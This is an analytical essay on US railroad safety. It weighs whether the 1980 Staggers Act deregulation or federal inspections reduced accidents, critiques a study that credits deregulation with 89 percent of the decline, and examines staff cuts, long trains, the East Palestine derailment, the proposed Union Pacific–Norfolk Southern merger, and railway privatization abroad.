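Releases of hazardous materials per train-mile fell by 77 percent between 1978 and 1995, about as much as the accident rate. Railroads carried over a third more chemicals in 1995 than in 1976, so each accident might have been expected to release more. Tougher tank cars probably helped prevent that. Federal rules required changes such as stronger ends and couplings less likely to separate in a derailment and let one car puncture the next.

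The number of people evacuated shows no clear trend, because it depends on where a train derails. In 1986 a tank car of phosphorus derailed in Miamisburg, Ohio, and forced 30,000 people to evacuate. In 1995 the national total was 2,852.

#### Road crossings

Deaths at railroad crossings began to fall long before deregulation. Savage's comparison with the early 2000s suggests there were about 1,400 in 1970, and the Daily Herald reported 917 in 1975. Deaths per motor vehicle had been falling quickly since 1967.

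Railroads were legally required to install gates and lights, but many could not afford them as road traffic grew. In 1973 Congress began offering states 90 percent of the cost of improving public crossings, and it extended the funding in 1976, 1978 and 1982. States chose which crossings to improve. The death rate had been falling since 1967, before the funding began, but the money probably helped to keep it falling. Public education and line closures may also have helped.

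Collisions at railroad crossings fell from 9,461 in 1981 to 1,934 in 2009, but had risen to 2,264 by 2024, according to *Collisions & Casualties by Year* (2025) by Operation Lifesaver, a rail safety education group. Over the same years, deaths fell from 728 to 249 and then rose slightly to 263.

#### Trespassers

Trespasser deaths relative to the US population fell from 1967 to 1975, then leveled off at about 40 percent below their 1960 level. According to Savage, most victims are single men who have been drinking heavily and use the track as a place to socialize. Replacing a line's rails does not make trespassers safer.

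Operation Lifesaver's *Trespassing Casualties by State* (2026) gives a preliminary total of 789 trespasser deaths in 2025, about 70 percent more than in 2015. Trespassing and crossing deaths have long kept the overall death rate high. In 1993, railroad deaths per train-mile were only 1 percent lower than in 1976, even though the accident rate had fallen by well over half. In 2024, 963 people died on the railroads, the second-highest number in at least 20 years.

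## Was it deregulation or safety regulation that made railroads safer?

Deregulation probably did more than safety regulation to reduce railroad accidents after 1981, but nobody has convincingly measured how much each contributed. Within a few years, railroads began to earn more, spend more on track and receive more visits from federal inspectors. According to the best-known estimate, the Staggers Act accounts for 89 percent of the long-run fall in the accident rate, but the data are too limited to support such a precise figure.

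### Two explanations for better track

Railroads and safety regulators agree that higher spending improved the track in the 1980s, but disagree about why spending rose. The railroads say their track had decayed because they were short of money. They say that once the Staggers Act let them earn a reasonable return, they renewed the track for their own benefit, since derailments are expensive.

The FRA told a House hearing in 1995 that after deregulation the railroads "simply had the money" to respond better when it prompted them. In this view, profits paid for the repairs, but inspectors made sure they happened. Savage (1998), in *The Economics of Railroad Safety*, also quotes the agency's claim that its safety program had obviously contributed a great deal, though the agency admitted that nobody could prove how to divide the credit. Savage agrees that the statistics are uncertain but doubts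 that the contribution was obvious.

Policymakers still argue over the answer. In *Mandated Reciprocal Switching May Cause More Railroad Worker Accidents and Casualties*, McLaughlin (2022) opposed a plan to make railroads hand over some customers' cars to competing railroads. He argued that the rule would add dangerous yard work and discourage the investment that keeps trains safe.

The two explanations differ most clearly on what a profitable railroad would do without inspectors. Bridges offer a partial test because, according to GAO's *Federal Railroad Administration's New Approach to Railroad Safety* (1997), the FRA had no regulations on the structural condition of the country's 100,700 railroad bridges. Yet Savage reports that no major bridge had collapsed since the 1940s, except because of floods or collisions.

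Railroads kept their bridges standing without detailed federal rules, even in the 1960s and 1970s, when many railroads were poor. Their bridge record is therefore not evidence that safety required either detailed rules or profits. A collapsed bridge closes a whole line and costs a great deal to replace, which may be why managers protected bridges while letting track decay.

### Which change came first?

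The order of events is awkward for the railroads' explanation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 1970s | The FRA writes its track standards |
| 1975–78 | The rate of track-caused accidents rises by two thirds |
| 1978 | Track inspections begin to rise sharply, and the accident rate peaks |
| October 1980 | The Staggers Act becomes law |
| 1982 | The largest railroads' capital spending per mile of track begins to rise considerably |

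About 30 percent of the fall in the national accident rate between 1978 and 2002 came by 1980, too early for the Staggers Act to have had much effect. The timing of inspections better matches when the rate began to fall. Critics of the FRA's track standards point out that accidents kept rising for about six years after the standards were written, but the agency took most of that time to hire enough inspectors to enforce them.

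Inspectors could have reduced accidents even before the railroads had more money, because the federal standards set a maximum speed for each category of track. A railroad that could not afford repairs could keep a bad line open by running its trains more slowly. Nobody seems to have measured how many accidents the lower speeds prevented.

Other changes could explain the early decline. Congress had already given railroads some freedom over prices in 1976, and Conrail was receiving federal subsidies that could pay for repairs. Some of the improvement may have been a return to normal after an unusually bad year.

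The inspectors may have achieved little. Savage cites a 1982 GAO review that found penalties were small and could take up to two years to arrive. Senior managers, who could have changed a railroad's maintenance program, rarely heard about violations. Although more than 90 percent of the inspectors had done similar work for railroads, they checked individual sections of track instead of judging how well a company maintained its whole network. GAO concluded that their main effect was to get individual defects fixed. Railroad managers complained that they had to take crews off planned renewal work to replace missing spikes for an inspector. If so, some inspections only changed the order of repairs.

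### Why inspections and investment are hard to separate

From the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, Savage found, track spending and the proportion of track inspected rose and fell together. A regression separates two causes by using the times or places where one changed and the other did not. If the two have a correlation of r, the variance of each estimated effect is multiplied by

1/(1 − r²)

With a hypothetical correlation of 0.95, the variance is about ten times as large as with no correlation, and the margin of error is more than three times as wide. Inspections could then have a substantial effect that is not statistically significant.

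Dennis (2002), in *Changes in Railroad Track Accident Rates*, tried to separate the effects of deregulation and safety regulation. He used a production function, which economists normally use to relate a factory's output to its labor and machinery. In his version, the output was track safety, and the inputs included investment and federal regulation. For 1983–94, he found that more investment in track significantly reduced accidents. Federal regulation had no significant effect, whether he measured it by inspections, defects or violations.

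This is the most direct evidence for the railroads' side, but it has three weaknesses. The data start in 1983, so they miss the years when inspections first surged and accidents began to fall. Inspectors may visit bad track more often, which would make inspections look less useful than they are. And if an inspector's visit leads a railroad to replace a mile of rail, the model attributes any safety gain to the investment, even though the railroad might not have made it without the visit. Dennis had also been senior economist at the railroads' trade association in the late 1990s, so his result suited an industry he had worked for.

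Accidents caused by faulty cars and locomotives provide another test, because here inspections and investment did not move together. Savage reports that equipment inspections per train-mile almost doubled between 1981 and 1983, then gradually fell almost to their 1981 level. The accident rate fell steadily throughout, to about a third of its 1981 level by the mid-1990s.

The equipment figures are evidence against a strong effect of inspections, but they do not clearly support the railroads' case either. The largest railroads' spending on equipment per train-mile fell during the 1980s, just as their profits were recovering. But these figures leave out spending by shippers and leasing companies, which were buying many of the new cars. The share of the fleet owned by shippers and leasing companies grew from about a quarter in 1980 to almost half in 1996.

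Equipment inspections may also have had little effect because inspectors concentrated on the wrong faults. In a 1994 campaign in five southern states, they found defects in 10.4 percent of 16,088 freight cars. They found faulty handholds, steps or similar fittings on 6.4 percent of the cars, but faulty wheels, axles, bodies or couplers on only 3.1 percent. A bent handhold can injure a worker but is unlikely to derail a train. Inspecting track for broken rails could do more good.

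When the FRA moved toward cooperation with the railroads in the 1990s, inspections fell by 23 percent, from 68,715 in 1994 to 53,113 in 1995. The national accident rate stopped falling at about the same time. This fits the FRA's explanation, but progress had been slowing since 1987, and the agency was replacing some inspections with meetings about each railroad's wider safety problems. GAO could not find a direct link between railroads' operations and their safety in the available data.

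### Measuring regulation by counting words

In a 2016 study, Jerry Ellig and Patrick McLaughlin measured the rules instead of the inspections, using RegData, a database McLaughlin had helped create. Both worked at the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University that generally favors lighter regulation.

RegData counts "shall", "must", "may not", "prohibited" and "required" in the Code of Federal Regulations, the government's annual collection of its rules. Software then estimates the probability that each part of the code concerns railroads. A part with 200 of these words and a 90 percent probability adds 180 to the railroad total. The weighting matters because the ICC also regulated trucking, so some of its rules weren't about railroads.

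By this measure, FRA safety regulation more than quadrupled between 1975 and 2013. ICC economic regulation declined slowly after 1980 and did not fall substantially until 1986. The count largely misses the Staggers Act because Congress freed most prices directly and the ICC's decisions on individual prices and line closures were never in the code. Ellig and McLaughlin therefore added a variable, S, that equals 0 through 1980 and 1 from 1981.

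They applied their model to the seven largest freight railroads and Conrail, using accident rates for 1978–2013 and word counts from two years earlier. In simplified form, the model is

accident rate = a + b₀S + b₁S/n + b₂F + b₃FS + b₄E + b₅ES + time trend + other factors

F is the word count for safety rules, E is the word count for economic rules, and n is the number of years since the act. The term with n lets the act's effect build gradually. The terms FS and ES let the rules have different effects before and after 1980. Other factors include lasting differences between railroads and, in some versions, recessions and mergers.

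Before the Staggers Act, each additional safety restriction was associated with about one fewer accident per 100 million train-miles. Afterward, they had no significant relationship with accidents. More economic regulation was associated with more accidents before the act but not after it. In the version of their analysis that accounts for differences between railroads, Ellig and McLaughlin attribute to the act about 89 percent of the decline in the accident rate from 1978 to 2013.

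They explain the results by arguing that price regulation had weakened railroads' normal reasons to avoid accidents, and that safety rules made up for this until deregulation restored those reasons. They cite Golbe (1983), *Product Safety in a Regulated Industry*, among other sources, for the view that a railroad near bankruptcy takes more risks. The FRA's explanation instead implies that its rules should have become more effective once railroads could afford to follow them.

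Ellig and McLaughlin give 89 percent as an upper figure and say that the act "may be responsible" for most of the fall. The Mercatus Center's summary of the study, also titled *The Regulatory Determinants of Railroad Safety*, says without this caution that the act accounted for about 89 percent of the fall. In *The Railway Safety Act Targets the Wrong Margin*, McLaughlin uses the finding to argue against new federal rail safety legislation.

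### Is the 89 percent figure believable?

The figure implies an unlikely counterfactual. In the study, the accident rate fell from 2,292 per 100 million train-miles in 1978 to 358 in 2013. (These rates are higher than the national ones, which cover more railroads and may count train-miles differently.) If the Staggers Act caused 89 percent of that fall, the 2013 rate without it would have been

358 + 0.89 × (2,292 − 358) = 2,079

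That is only 9 percent below the 1978 peak. The national rate had already fallen by about 22 percent by 1980, so the railroads would have had to lose much of that progress and then gain nothing from 33 more years of better technology. Continued decay under the old system might have made this possible, but the study has little evidence about what would have happened.

Only 24 of the study's 274 observations come from before 1981. They cover three years, starting with the worst one. The variable S can capture anything that made those three years different from the next 33, including the rapid growth in inspections. The time trend removes only changes that happened at a steady pace.

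The result also depends on how the study handles time. When Ellig and McLaughlin analyzed yearly changes in the accident rate instead of its level, S was no longer statistically significant, although the term for the act's early effect was. They also analyzed only the three years before and after the act, and say the results were similar. But the equation for that period, as printed, implies 107 fewer accidents per 100 million train-miles in the first year and 183 more accidents by the third.

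There is a more basic problem with how they calculate the act's effect. In the first version of the model, b₀ is −1,873 and b₁ is 1,139, so for 2013 they calculate

−1,873 + 1,139 × 0.03 = −1,839

This leaves out FS and ES, which also change when S goes from 0 to 1. The answer is therefore the act's effect on a railroad with no federal safety or economic rules at all. Using the average word counts in the data, 3,775 for safety rules and 3,224 for economic rules, the full calculation is

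−1,839 + 1.13 × 3,775 − 0.43 × 3,224 = about +1,040

Taken literally, this means the Staggers Act caused a large increase in accidents, which is not believable. With the lowest safety count and the highest economic count in the data, which are probably closer to conditions in 1980, the estimate is about −2,030, larger than the entire decline. The version of the model that produced the 89 percent figure has similar values for these terms, so it has the same problem. The estimates vary so much because the model extends a pattern from a few years around 1980 over three decades in which the number of safety rules grew enormously.

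Word counts are also a poor measure of enforcement. The FRA's count dipped briefly in the late 1970s, while its inspections were rising sharply. One FRA rule made railroads discard wheels with certain heat marks. After the agency tightened it in 1980, the rule cost about $100 million a year. The agency agreed in 1995 not to enforce the rule but left it in the regulations, where RegData would still count it.

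All the railroads have the same word count in any given year, so the finding that safety rules worked before the act depends on only five different values, for 1976 to 1980, although the study has 40 observations. The finding that later rules had no effect uses many more years, but it concerns only added rules, so it does not show that railroads would have stayed safe if Congress had abolished the original track standards.

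The study's evidence on how deregulation made railroads safer is stronger for switching than for investment. After the act, the share of train-miles spent on switching fell at all eight railroads. McLaughlin calculates that in 2019 an hour of switching on the largest railroads produced 3.7 times as many accidents as an hour of normal running. For investment, the study finds a strong effect of the act only when the model excludes the word counts, and no clear effect when it includes them.

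### Deaths on the railroads

Clarke and Loeb (2005), in *The Determinants of Train Fatalities*, studied deaths instead of accidents. They used one equation for trespassers, one for people at road crossings, and one for passengers and employees. They estimated the three together because an unmeasured influence in one year could affect all three kinds of death.

They found no sign that deregulation had increased deaths, and higher spending on safety was associated with fewer deaths. Higher alcohol consumption was associated with more deaths among trespassers and among passengers and employees. More freight traffic was associated with more deaths among trespassers and at crossings.

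These results contradict the fear that deregulation would kill people, but they do not establish why railroads became safer, because both sides expect safety spending to save lives. Most of the victims are also trespassers and motorists, so even a large improvement in track might barely affect the number of deaths.

### How much credit each cause deserves

Some of the improvement may have required both higher profits and inspections. Suppose a railroad would like to spend $8,000 a year on each mile of track, but meeting the federal standards would take $10,000. If it can afford only $7,000, it will spend $7,000 however often inspectors visit. If its profits rise until it can afford $12,000, it will spend $8,000 without inspections and $10,000 if inspectors enforce the standards.

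Profits alone explain the first $1,000 of the increase. The other $2,000 depends on both profits and enforcement, so there is no correct way to divide it between them. But if the railroad would have chosen to spend $12,000 anyway, the inspectors add nothing to the increase.

Railroads probably varied in whether they exceeded the federal safety standards. A derailment on a busy main line is so expensive that a profitable railroad has good reason to do more than the standards require. A line with little traffic earns less, so its owner is more likely to do only what the law requires. Inspectors can make the most difference on those lines, but fewer trains benefit.

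The Staggers Act explains little or none of the fall in accidents from 1978 to 1980. Inspections, federal money and recovery from a bad year are each plausible causes of part of it. After 1981, deregulation probably did more than safety regulation to reduce accidents. It gave railroads the income to renew their track and made it easier for them to close bad lines and run trains with less switching. Federal track inspectors could not have produced most of those changes. They may have made some railroads repair track sooner or better, but the evidence that they had a large effect after the early 1980s is weak.

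Comparing track spending with track inspections leaves out safety programs that did not depend on railroad profits in the same way. Savage considers the federal alcohol and drug testing rules very beneficial, and taxpayers paid for most of the improvements at public road crossings.

The American record cannot show whether deregulation would have made railroads safer without safety regulation, because track standards and inspectors were in place throughout. Evidence from other countries does not settle the question either. The OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010) found no evidence that privatizing or deregulating railroads had made them less safe, but few studies were available, and governments had generally spent much more on safety regulation when they made these changes.

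## Has cost-cutting at profitable railroads made them less safe?

The largest US railroads cut more than a quarter of their jobs between 2011 and 2021 while their profits rose, but their overall accident rates did not clearly get worse. Derailments caused by the way workers assemble and handle trains did become more common from 2019, when trains were also getting longer. These derailments are too few to change the overall rate much, and researchers disagree about whether longer trains lead to more derailments in total.

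Supporters of the Staggers Act say that railroads repaired their track once they could afford to. That argument applies to railroads that were short of money. A profitable railroad can pay for every repair that saves more than it costs, but its managers may still cut spending too far if shareholders reward them for lower costs this year and the resulting accidents come later.

### Fewer workers and longer trains

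Many of the cuts came with a strategy called precision scheduled railroading. Railroads used to hold many trains until they had enough loaded cars. Under the new strategy, trains run between fixed points on fixed schedules, and the railroad tries to move the same freight with fewer workers, cars and locomotives. Canadian National adopted it in 1998, and five other large railroads followed between 2012 and 2019, according to the National Academies' *Long Freight Trains* (2024), a study that Congress ordered. BNSF was the only large railroad that did not adopt it.

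GAO's *Information on Precision-Scheduled Railroading* (2022) shows how the seven largest railroads changed.

| Measure | Change, 2011 to 2021 |
|---|---|
| Freight carried, in ton-miles | −11 percent |
| All employees | −28 percent |
| Equipment maintenance workers | −40 percent |
| Train crews | −27 percent |
| Track and structures workers | −22 percent |
| Locomotives | −5 percent |
| Freight cars that railroads own or lease | −32 percent |

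Each remaining employee handled about 24 percent more freight. Each equipment maintenance worker had about 58 percent more locomotives to look after, but only 13 percent more railroad cars. Some railroads told GAO that their car fleets had shrunk because shippers were buying and maintaining more of their own.

The average operating ratio fell from 73 to 62 percent over the same years, and revenue left after operating expenses rose from almost $18 billion to more than $28 billion. Some railroads aimed for a ratio of 60 percent. The 2021 figures imply total revenue of about $75 billion, so the industry would have had to cut annual expenses by about another $1.5 billion to reach that goal without raising revenue.

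Unlike in the 1980s, the railroads' investment fell as their profits rose. Capital spending peaked at $16.7 billion in 2015 and fell to $10.2 billion in 2021, the lowest of the period even before adjusting for inflation. Spending would have fallen somewhat anyway once railroads had installed positive train control, a legally required system that automatically slows or stops a train at risk of colliding or taking a curve too fast.

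The new strategy does not explain all the job cuts. CSX began cutting jobs in 2015, two years before adopting it, and BNSF cut 9 percent of its workforce without adopting it. Kansas City Southern did adopt it, and its workforce stayed about the same size or grew slightly.

### Warnings from workers and inspectors

Before a train leaves, a qualified employee has to check each car for faults such as cracked wheels. Workers and federal inspectors told GAO that railroads allowed too little time for these checks and increasingly gave them to conductors, who may have less training than mechanics. Some inspectors reported more broken wheels and other defects in certain places. A union representative said that one railroad had cut classroom training for new engineers and conductors from 18 weeks to 6.

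The railroads generally said that the changes had improved safety or made no difference, though one said that derailments rose while its employees were getting used to the new system. The inspectors are probably the most neutral witnesses, because unions want to protect jobs and railroads want to protect profits. But GAO chose its interviewees to hear a range of views, so their answers cannot show how common the problems were.

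The FRA found no statistically significant relationship between the date a railroad adopted the strategy and its number of accidents. Because railroads adopted it at different times, researchers can compare, for example, one that adopted it in 2017 with one that adopted it in 2019. They could not make such comparisons with the 1980 laws, which applied to every carrier at once. The comparison is less informative if railroads begin cutting staff before the official adoption date, as CSX did.

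The test could also miss a moderate increase. Suppose a railroad normally has 50 main-line derailments a year. Chance could easily move the count by 14 in either direction, so a real increase of 15 percent would not stand out in a single year. Positive train control may also have prevented some accidents while staff cuts caused others. The FRA calls the data inconclusive and notes that defects can take time to become bad enough to cause an accident.

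### Why long trains are harder to control

Railroads have run very long unit trains of coal or ore for decades, but more recently they have lengthened manifest trains, which mix many kinds of cars, some full and some empty. The National Academies cite research by Zhang and colleagues on main-line derailments from 1996 to 2018. Manifest trains had 40 percent more derailments per ton-mile than loaded unit trains, and more than four times as many caused by human error.

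In an ordinary freight train, the signal to brake is a change in air pressure that travels back from the front locomotive, so the front cars slow down first and the rear cars push against them. If the push is strong enough, it can force a car's wheels over the rail, especially on a curve. When the locomotives pull hard, the train stretches, and a light car on a curve can tip toward the inside. A longer train usually produces larger forces, and different parts of it may be climbing, descending and turning at the same time.

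Railroads can reduce these forces by placing radio-controlled locomotives along the train and keeping empty cars away from dangerous positions. Each railroad writes its own rules for this. Canadian National, for example, limits manifest trains to 12,000 feet with these radio-controlled locomotives and 10,000 feet without them. The FRA does not set such rules or check whether railroads follow their own.

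The National Academies committee counted main-line derailments at the four largest railroads from causes linked to these forces, such as bad braking, poorly placed cars and broken couplers. The rate rose from about 0.005 per billion gross ton-miles in 2018 to 0.018 in 2020, then fell to 0.014 in 2021. Gross ton-miles include the weight of the train itself. If they were about twice the 1.4 trillion ton-miles of freight railroads carried in 2020, that year's rate works out to about 50 derailments.

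The committee then compared each railroad's rate with its average number of cars per train in every year from 2005 to 2022. All four railroads had more of these derailments in years with longer trains, including BNSF, which did not adopt precision scheduling. Norfolk Southern had 11 of the 16 highest yearly rates, and its rate was the most strongly linked to train length.

The committee reports less than a 1 percent chance that the link is accidental. That overstates the certainty, because it treats 72 yearly figures as independent when a railroad's trains and practices change slowly from year to year. The timing doesn't fit perfectly either, since the derailment rate fell from 2020 to 2021 even though the average train grew from about 72 cars to 89. Staff cuts and pandemic disruptions could also have contributed to the high rate in 2020.

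Better data could have settled some of this. The committee asked the railroads, through their trade association, for data on the type and length of their trains. The National Academies report that the association wanted to approve the methods of analysis in advance and would provide only heavily aggregated data, which ruled out a closer study. Vantuono reports in *TRB Releases Long-Train ‘Consensus Study’* that the association later said the committee's work "has several shortcomings".

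### Do fewer trains make up for longer ones?

Railroads argue that longer trains are safer overall because they need fewer of them. Schafer and Barkan (2008), in *Relationship between train length and accident causes and rates*, reached the same conclusion by separating accidents that depend on the number of trains from those that depend on the number of cars. A crew's mistake is mostly a risk for each train, while a broken wheel is a risk for each car. If a railroad moves N cars in trains of L cars each, the expected number of accidents per mile is

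(N/L) × (a + bL) = N × (a/L + b)

Here a is the risk that each train adds and b is the risk that each car adds. The total falls as L rises because the railroad runs fewer trains with the same number of cars. It can rise only if cars become more dangerous in longer trains, as they might if the forces between them grow. If this effect adds cL² to each train's risk, the total becomes N × (a/L + b + cL), which falls until L reaches √(a/c) and then rises. Longer trains could therefore have reduced the total risk up to some length and increased it beyond that.

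Madsen, Dillon and colleagues tested this in *The Relationship between Freight Train Length and the Risk of Derailment*, using accident records from 2013 to 2022. Railroads report the length of trains that derail, but no public figures cover the length of trains that arrive safely. As a substitute, Madsen and colleagues used collisions in which a driver tried to beat a train across a road crossing. A driver can rarely see how long an approaching train is, so the trains in these collisions should be close to a random sample of the trains on the line.

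Suppose that 100-car trains have twice as many derailments as 50-car trains but only half as many of these collisions. Half as many collisions would imply that half as many long trains were running, so each long train was four times as likely to derail. The researchers compared 1,073 derailments with 1,585 collisions from the same counties and years, and controlled for track quality, visibility and other differences. If drivers sometimes take more risks to avoid waiting for a train they can see is long, the method would make long trains look safer than they are.

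Researchers found that a train's odds of derailing are proportional to its length raised to the power of 1.15. Running half as many trains, each twice as long, therefore slightly raises the total risk of derailment. With an exponent of 1, the total would stay the same, because each train's risk would double while the number of trains halved.

| Cars per train | Risk for each train, compared with 50 cars | Trains needed | Total derailments, compared with 50 cars | 95 percent range from the published standard error |
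|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 100 | 2.2 | 1/2 | 1.11 | 0.97 to 1.27 |
| 200 | 5.0 | 1/4 | 1.24 | 0.94 to 1.62 |

For 100-car trains, the range in the last column is much wider than the 1.10 to 1.12 that Madsen and colleagues give. The exponent has a standard error of 0.10, so its 95 percent range runs from about 0.95 to 1.35 and includes 1. The study is strong evidence that a long train is more likely to derail than a short one, but only weak evidence that moving the same freight in longer trains causes more derailments. The best estimate is a modest increase, but the data are also consistent with no increase or a small decrease.

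The total number of derailments also doesn't measure how severe they are. More cars tend to derail when a long train has an accident, and the chance of a chemical release rises with the number of derailed cars. Longer trains could therefore do more harm even if derailments did not become more common.

### East Palestine

On February 3, 2023, 38 cars of a 151-car Norfolk Southern train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. Hazardous chemicals escaped, and more than 2,000 residents had to leave their homes. Many people took the accident as proof that cost-cutting had made railroads dangerous.

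The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major accidents, found that an overheated wheel bearing had failed and caused the derailment. Video showed the bearing on fire more than 20 miles before the derailment, but trackside detectors did not measure its temperature accurately, according to AP's *NTSB concludes flaming wheel bearing caused east Ohio derailment* (2024). Three days after the derailment, Norfolk Southern and its contractors blew open five tank cars and burned the vinyl chloride inside. The NTSB judged that this was unnecessary.

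The NTSB's *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* lists safety issues that the board wanted others to fix, including detectors that did not identify the hot bearing in time, poor training for volunteer firefighters, warning signs that burned away, slow sharing of information, and the continued use of an older type of tank car for hazardous cargo. The list does not mention staff cuts, rushed inspections or train length.

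This makes East Palestine a poor example of harm from job cuts. A fault inside a bearing can be hard to see in a yard, so a mechanic with more time might have missed it too. Train length probably did not cause the failure either. In Schafer and Barkan's terms, a bad bearing is a risk for each car. The same bearing could have derailed a shorter train, though perhaps with fewer cars behind it.

The case is more relevant to how much a profitable railroad spends on detection. More detectors, or alarms set at lower temperatures, would catch more failing bearings but cost money and stop more healthy trains. With or without precision scheduling, a railroad that compares those costs only with its own expected losses may install too few detectors, because residents bear part of the harm.

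Rail unions saw the derailment as part of a wider pattern. Three months after it, Regan (2023) told a House committee in *Getting Back on Track* that the industry's service, safety and staffing problems were "self-inflicted". The FRA also warned railroads about long trains that spring, after trains longer than 12,000 feet derailed in Springfield and Ravenna, Ohio, and Rockwell, Iowa. Those accidents are closer to what the critics feared, but four derailments are too few to show whether the risk had risen.

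### Reading the railroads' accident figures

The railroads' best reply is that their overall accident rate per train-mile was about 40 percent lower in 2025 than in 2005, by their trade association's count. If trains were still getting longer, this rate understates the improvement, because longer trains carry the same freight in fewer train-miles.

But the overall rate combines very different accidents. Madsen and colleagues found that only 2,906 of about 14,000 derailments between 2013 and 2022 involved freight trains on main lines. Most of the rest happened at low speed in yards and on sidings. If main-line derailments started at a fifth of the total and rose by half, while the others fell by a fifth, the total would still fall by 6 percent.

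Precision scheduling could produce this combination. Railroads closed yards so that workers would handle each car fewer times, which should prevent minor accidents. They also ran longer trains on the main line. The fairest test would therefore track main-line derailments per ton-mile by cause, and count the cars that derailed. The National Academies' figures come closest but end in 2022, so they cannot show whether railroads have since learned to handle longer trains.

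### New rules and the merger debate

After the East Palestine derailment, Senator Sherrod Brown introduced the Railway Safety Act of 2023, which would have required federal rules on train length. The debate continued in 2026, when a rail safety measure backed by President Trump went into a transportation funding bill. The railroads' trade association complained of "hypocrisy", according to a FreightWaves headline published with Chirls's article *STB conditionally accepts UP-NS rail merger application, wants more data*.

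The National Academies committee wanted the FRA to strengthen a 2020 rule that requires large railroads to write plans for reducing risk. It did not recommend a fixed limit on train length. The rule does not require a railroad to analyze the danger of every major change in operations, such as running longer trains, before making it. The FRA checks that a plan contains the required parts but does not judge its quality. The committee recommended that railroads explain how they would control the risks of each major change, and that trained auditors check whether they do.

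This approach suits the evidence better than a single limit, because a well-arranged 10,000-foot coal train may be safer than a badly arranged 7,000-foot manifest train. But the FRA would depend on the railroads' own analysis, and the railroads have been unwilling to give independent researchers the data needed to check it.

Union Pacific wants to buy Norfolk Southern for $85 billion and create the first railroad to cross the whole country. The Surface Transportation Board rejected the first application as incomplete in January 2026 and accepted a revised one in May. In September, Union Pacific (2026) announced that the board had unanimously refused opponents' requests to dismiss the revised application without a full review. A decision is likely in 2027.

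Opponents of Union Pacific's proposed acquisition of Norfolk Southern have focused on prices. Chemical companies, farm groups and two competing railroads worry that shippers with few alternatives will pay more, according to AP's *Union Pacific argues for its $85B acquisition of Norfolk Southern* (2026). *Regulators Finally Poised to Review America’s Biggest Rail Merger* (Baratta, 2026) reports that workers also oppose the deal.

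The strongest safety argument for the merger is that it would take trucks off the road. The two companies predict that 2.1 million truckloads a year would move to rail. If each truckload now travels 1,000 miles, that is 2.1 billion truck-miles a year. At the 2024 rate of 1.62 deaths per 100 million miles, about 34 people a year die in crashes involving those trucks. The number of lives saved would probably be lower, because long-distance trucks mostly use interstates, which are safer than average; trucks would still carry the freight to and from the railroad; and extra trains would kill some people at crossings. The companies also have an interest in a high forecast.

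The merger could make rail operations safer too, because cars would no longer change railroads in the middle of the country, which should mean less switching. But past mergers caused long disruptions while railroads combined their networks, and the new company plans to cut staff. AJC's *Take 2* (2026) reports that it would eliminate a quarter of the management jobs at Norfolk Southern's Atlanta headquarters and move another quarter to Omaha within three years. Union Pacific's chief executive, Jim Vena, says that the companies will combine slowly and that both are already successful, unlike many railroads in earlier mergers. Their success makes a return to the neglected track of the 1970s unlikely, but railroads did not make the cuts of the 2010s for lack of money.

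## Does competition lower safety in other industries?

Most researchers who have studied deregulated or privatized transport have found no decline in safety. The clearest evidence of harm from competition comes from private garages that test cars' exhaust on behalf of the government, whose customers want a lenient inspector.

### Reviews of transport deregulation

In 2006 Rune Elvik pooled 25 studies of transport deregulation in a meta-analysis for a Norwegian research program. A meta-analysis is a weighted average that normally gives more precise studies more influence. According to the OECD report on railway reform, 11 of the studies covered road transport, 10 aviation, 2 railways, and 2 shifts of traffic from one kind of transport to another. Deregulation had no apparent effect on air safety and no statistically significant effect on road safety, while railways became safer.

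Those 25 studies cover far fewer than 25 separate reforms. Eighteen are about the United States, and all the aviation studies examine American airlines. If something else made American flying safer in the 1980s, it would have affected the results of most of the aviation studies in the same way. Most of the researchers estimated what would have happened without the reform by extending the earlier trend in accidents. Elvik thought this was perhaps the most reasonable method, if the trend described the past well.

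Elvik was more cautious about railways. Only two studies met his standards, Savage's on the United States and one by Andrew Evans on Great Britain, and neither was an experiment. He therefore said the improvement in safety was statistically associated with deregulation but not necessarily caused by it. The two countries had also made very different reforms. Congress let private railroads set their own prices, while the British government sold a state railway and separated the track from the companies that run the trains.

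### Privatized railways in Britain and Japan

Evans, a professor at Imperial College London, also wrote the OECD report, so its account of Britain summarizes his own research. He fitted a trend to the accident rate under British Rail, the state operator, from 1967 (1971 for the last row of the table) until privatization in 1994. He then extended the trend to 2003 and compared it with what happened.

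| Type of accident | Expected from the old trend | Actual | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents to individuals, such as a person struck by a train (trespassers excluded) | 319 | 209 | 26 |
| Fatal train collisions and derailments | 10.8 | 9 | 5.0 |
| Fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles | 43.5 | 28 | 11.4 |
| Significant train accidents, mostly nonfatal | 1,146 | 915 | 55 |

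All four kinds of accident were less common than expected. In the first and last rows, the gap is about four times its standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Evans does not attribute the improvement to privatization, because other changes could have caused it. His trend is a better guide than any available for the American cases because it covers more than twenty years of steady decline, rather than three or four unusual years.

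The evidence on major crashes is much weaker. With a standard error of 5.0, the figures are consistent with anything from about 12 fewer fatal collisions and derailments than expected to about 8 more, an increase of about 75 percent. These crashes killed more people than expected, 59 instead of about 40, mainly because 31 died in a single collision at Ladbroke Grove in 1999.

The writer Christian Wolmar argued that the crashes at Ladbroke Grove and at Hatfield a year later would not have happened under British Rail. Evans finds this plausible but notes that British Rail might have had other accidents instead. People can investigate the crashes that follow a reform but not the ones it prevented, so a list of crashes makes reform look dangerous.

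Britain also hired many more safety officials. The Railway Inspectorate had 31 staff in 1988, 85 in 1995 and about 200 in 2006, when a new accident investigation body employed another 45. Evans thinks privatization caused most of this growth, because there were more companies and more paperwork to check. As in the United States, the record cannot show what would have happened if safety regulation had not changed.

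Evans found a similar pattern in Japan, which privatized its national railway in 1987. Train accidents per kilometer had been falling by 5 percent a year, and afterward the rate was usually a little below the old trend. The difference was not statistically significant, whether or not the analysis included the high-speed lines, which have very few accidents.

Privatization tests whether owners who want profits neglect safety, though it is an imperfect test of competition because a private company can be a monopoly. There is little good evidence on that question either. Egan and colleagues searched for studies of how privatization had affected health and safety in any industry in developed countries since 1945. Of 13,532 candidates, only 11 were usable, ten of them British. None gave robust evidence of more injuries among workers or customers. The best of the 11 did find more stress-related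 illness among employees after a privatized company cut its workforce.

### Companies that are short of money

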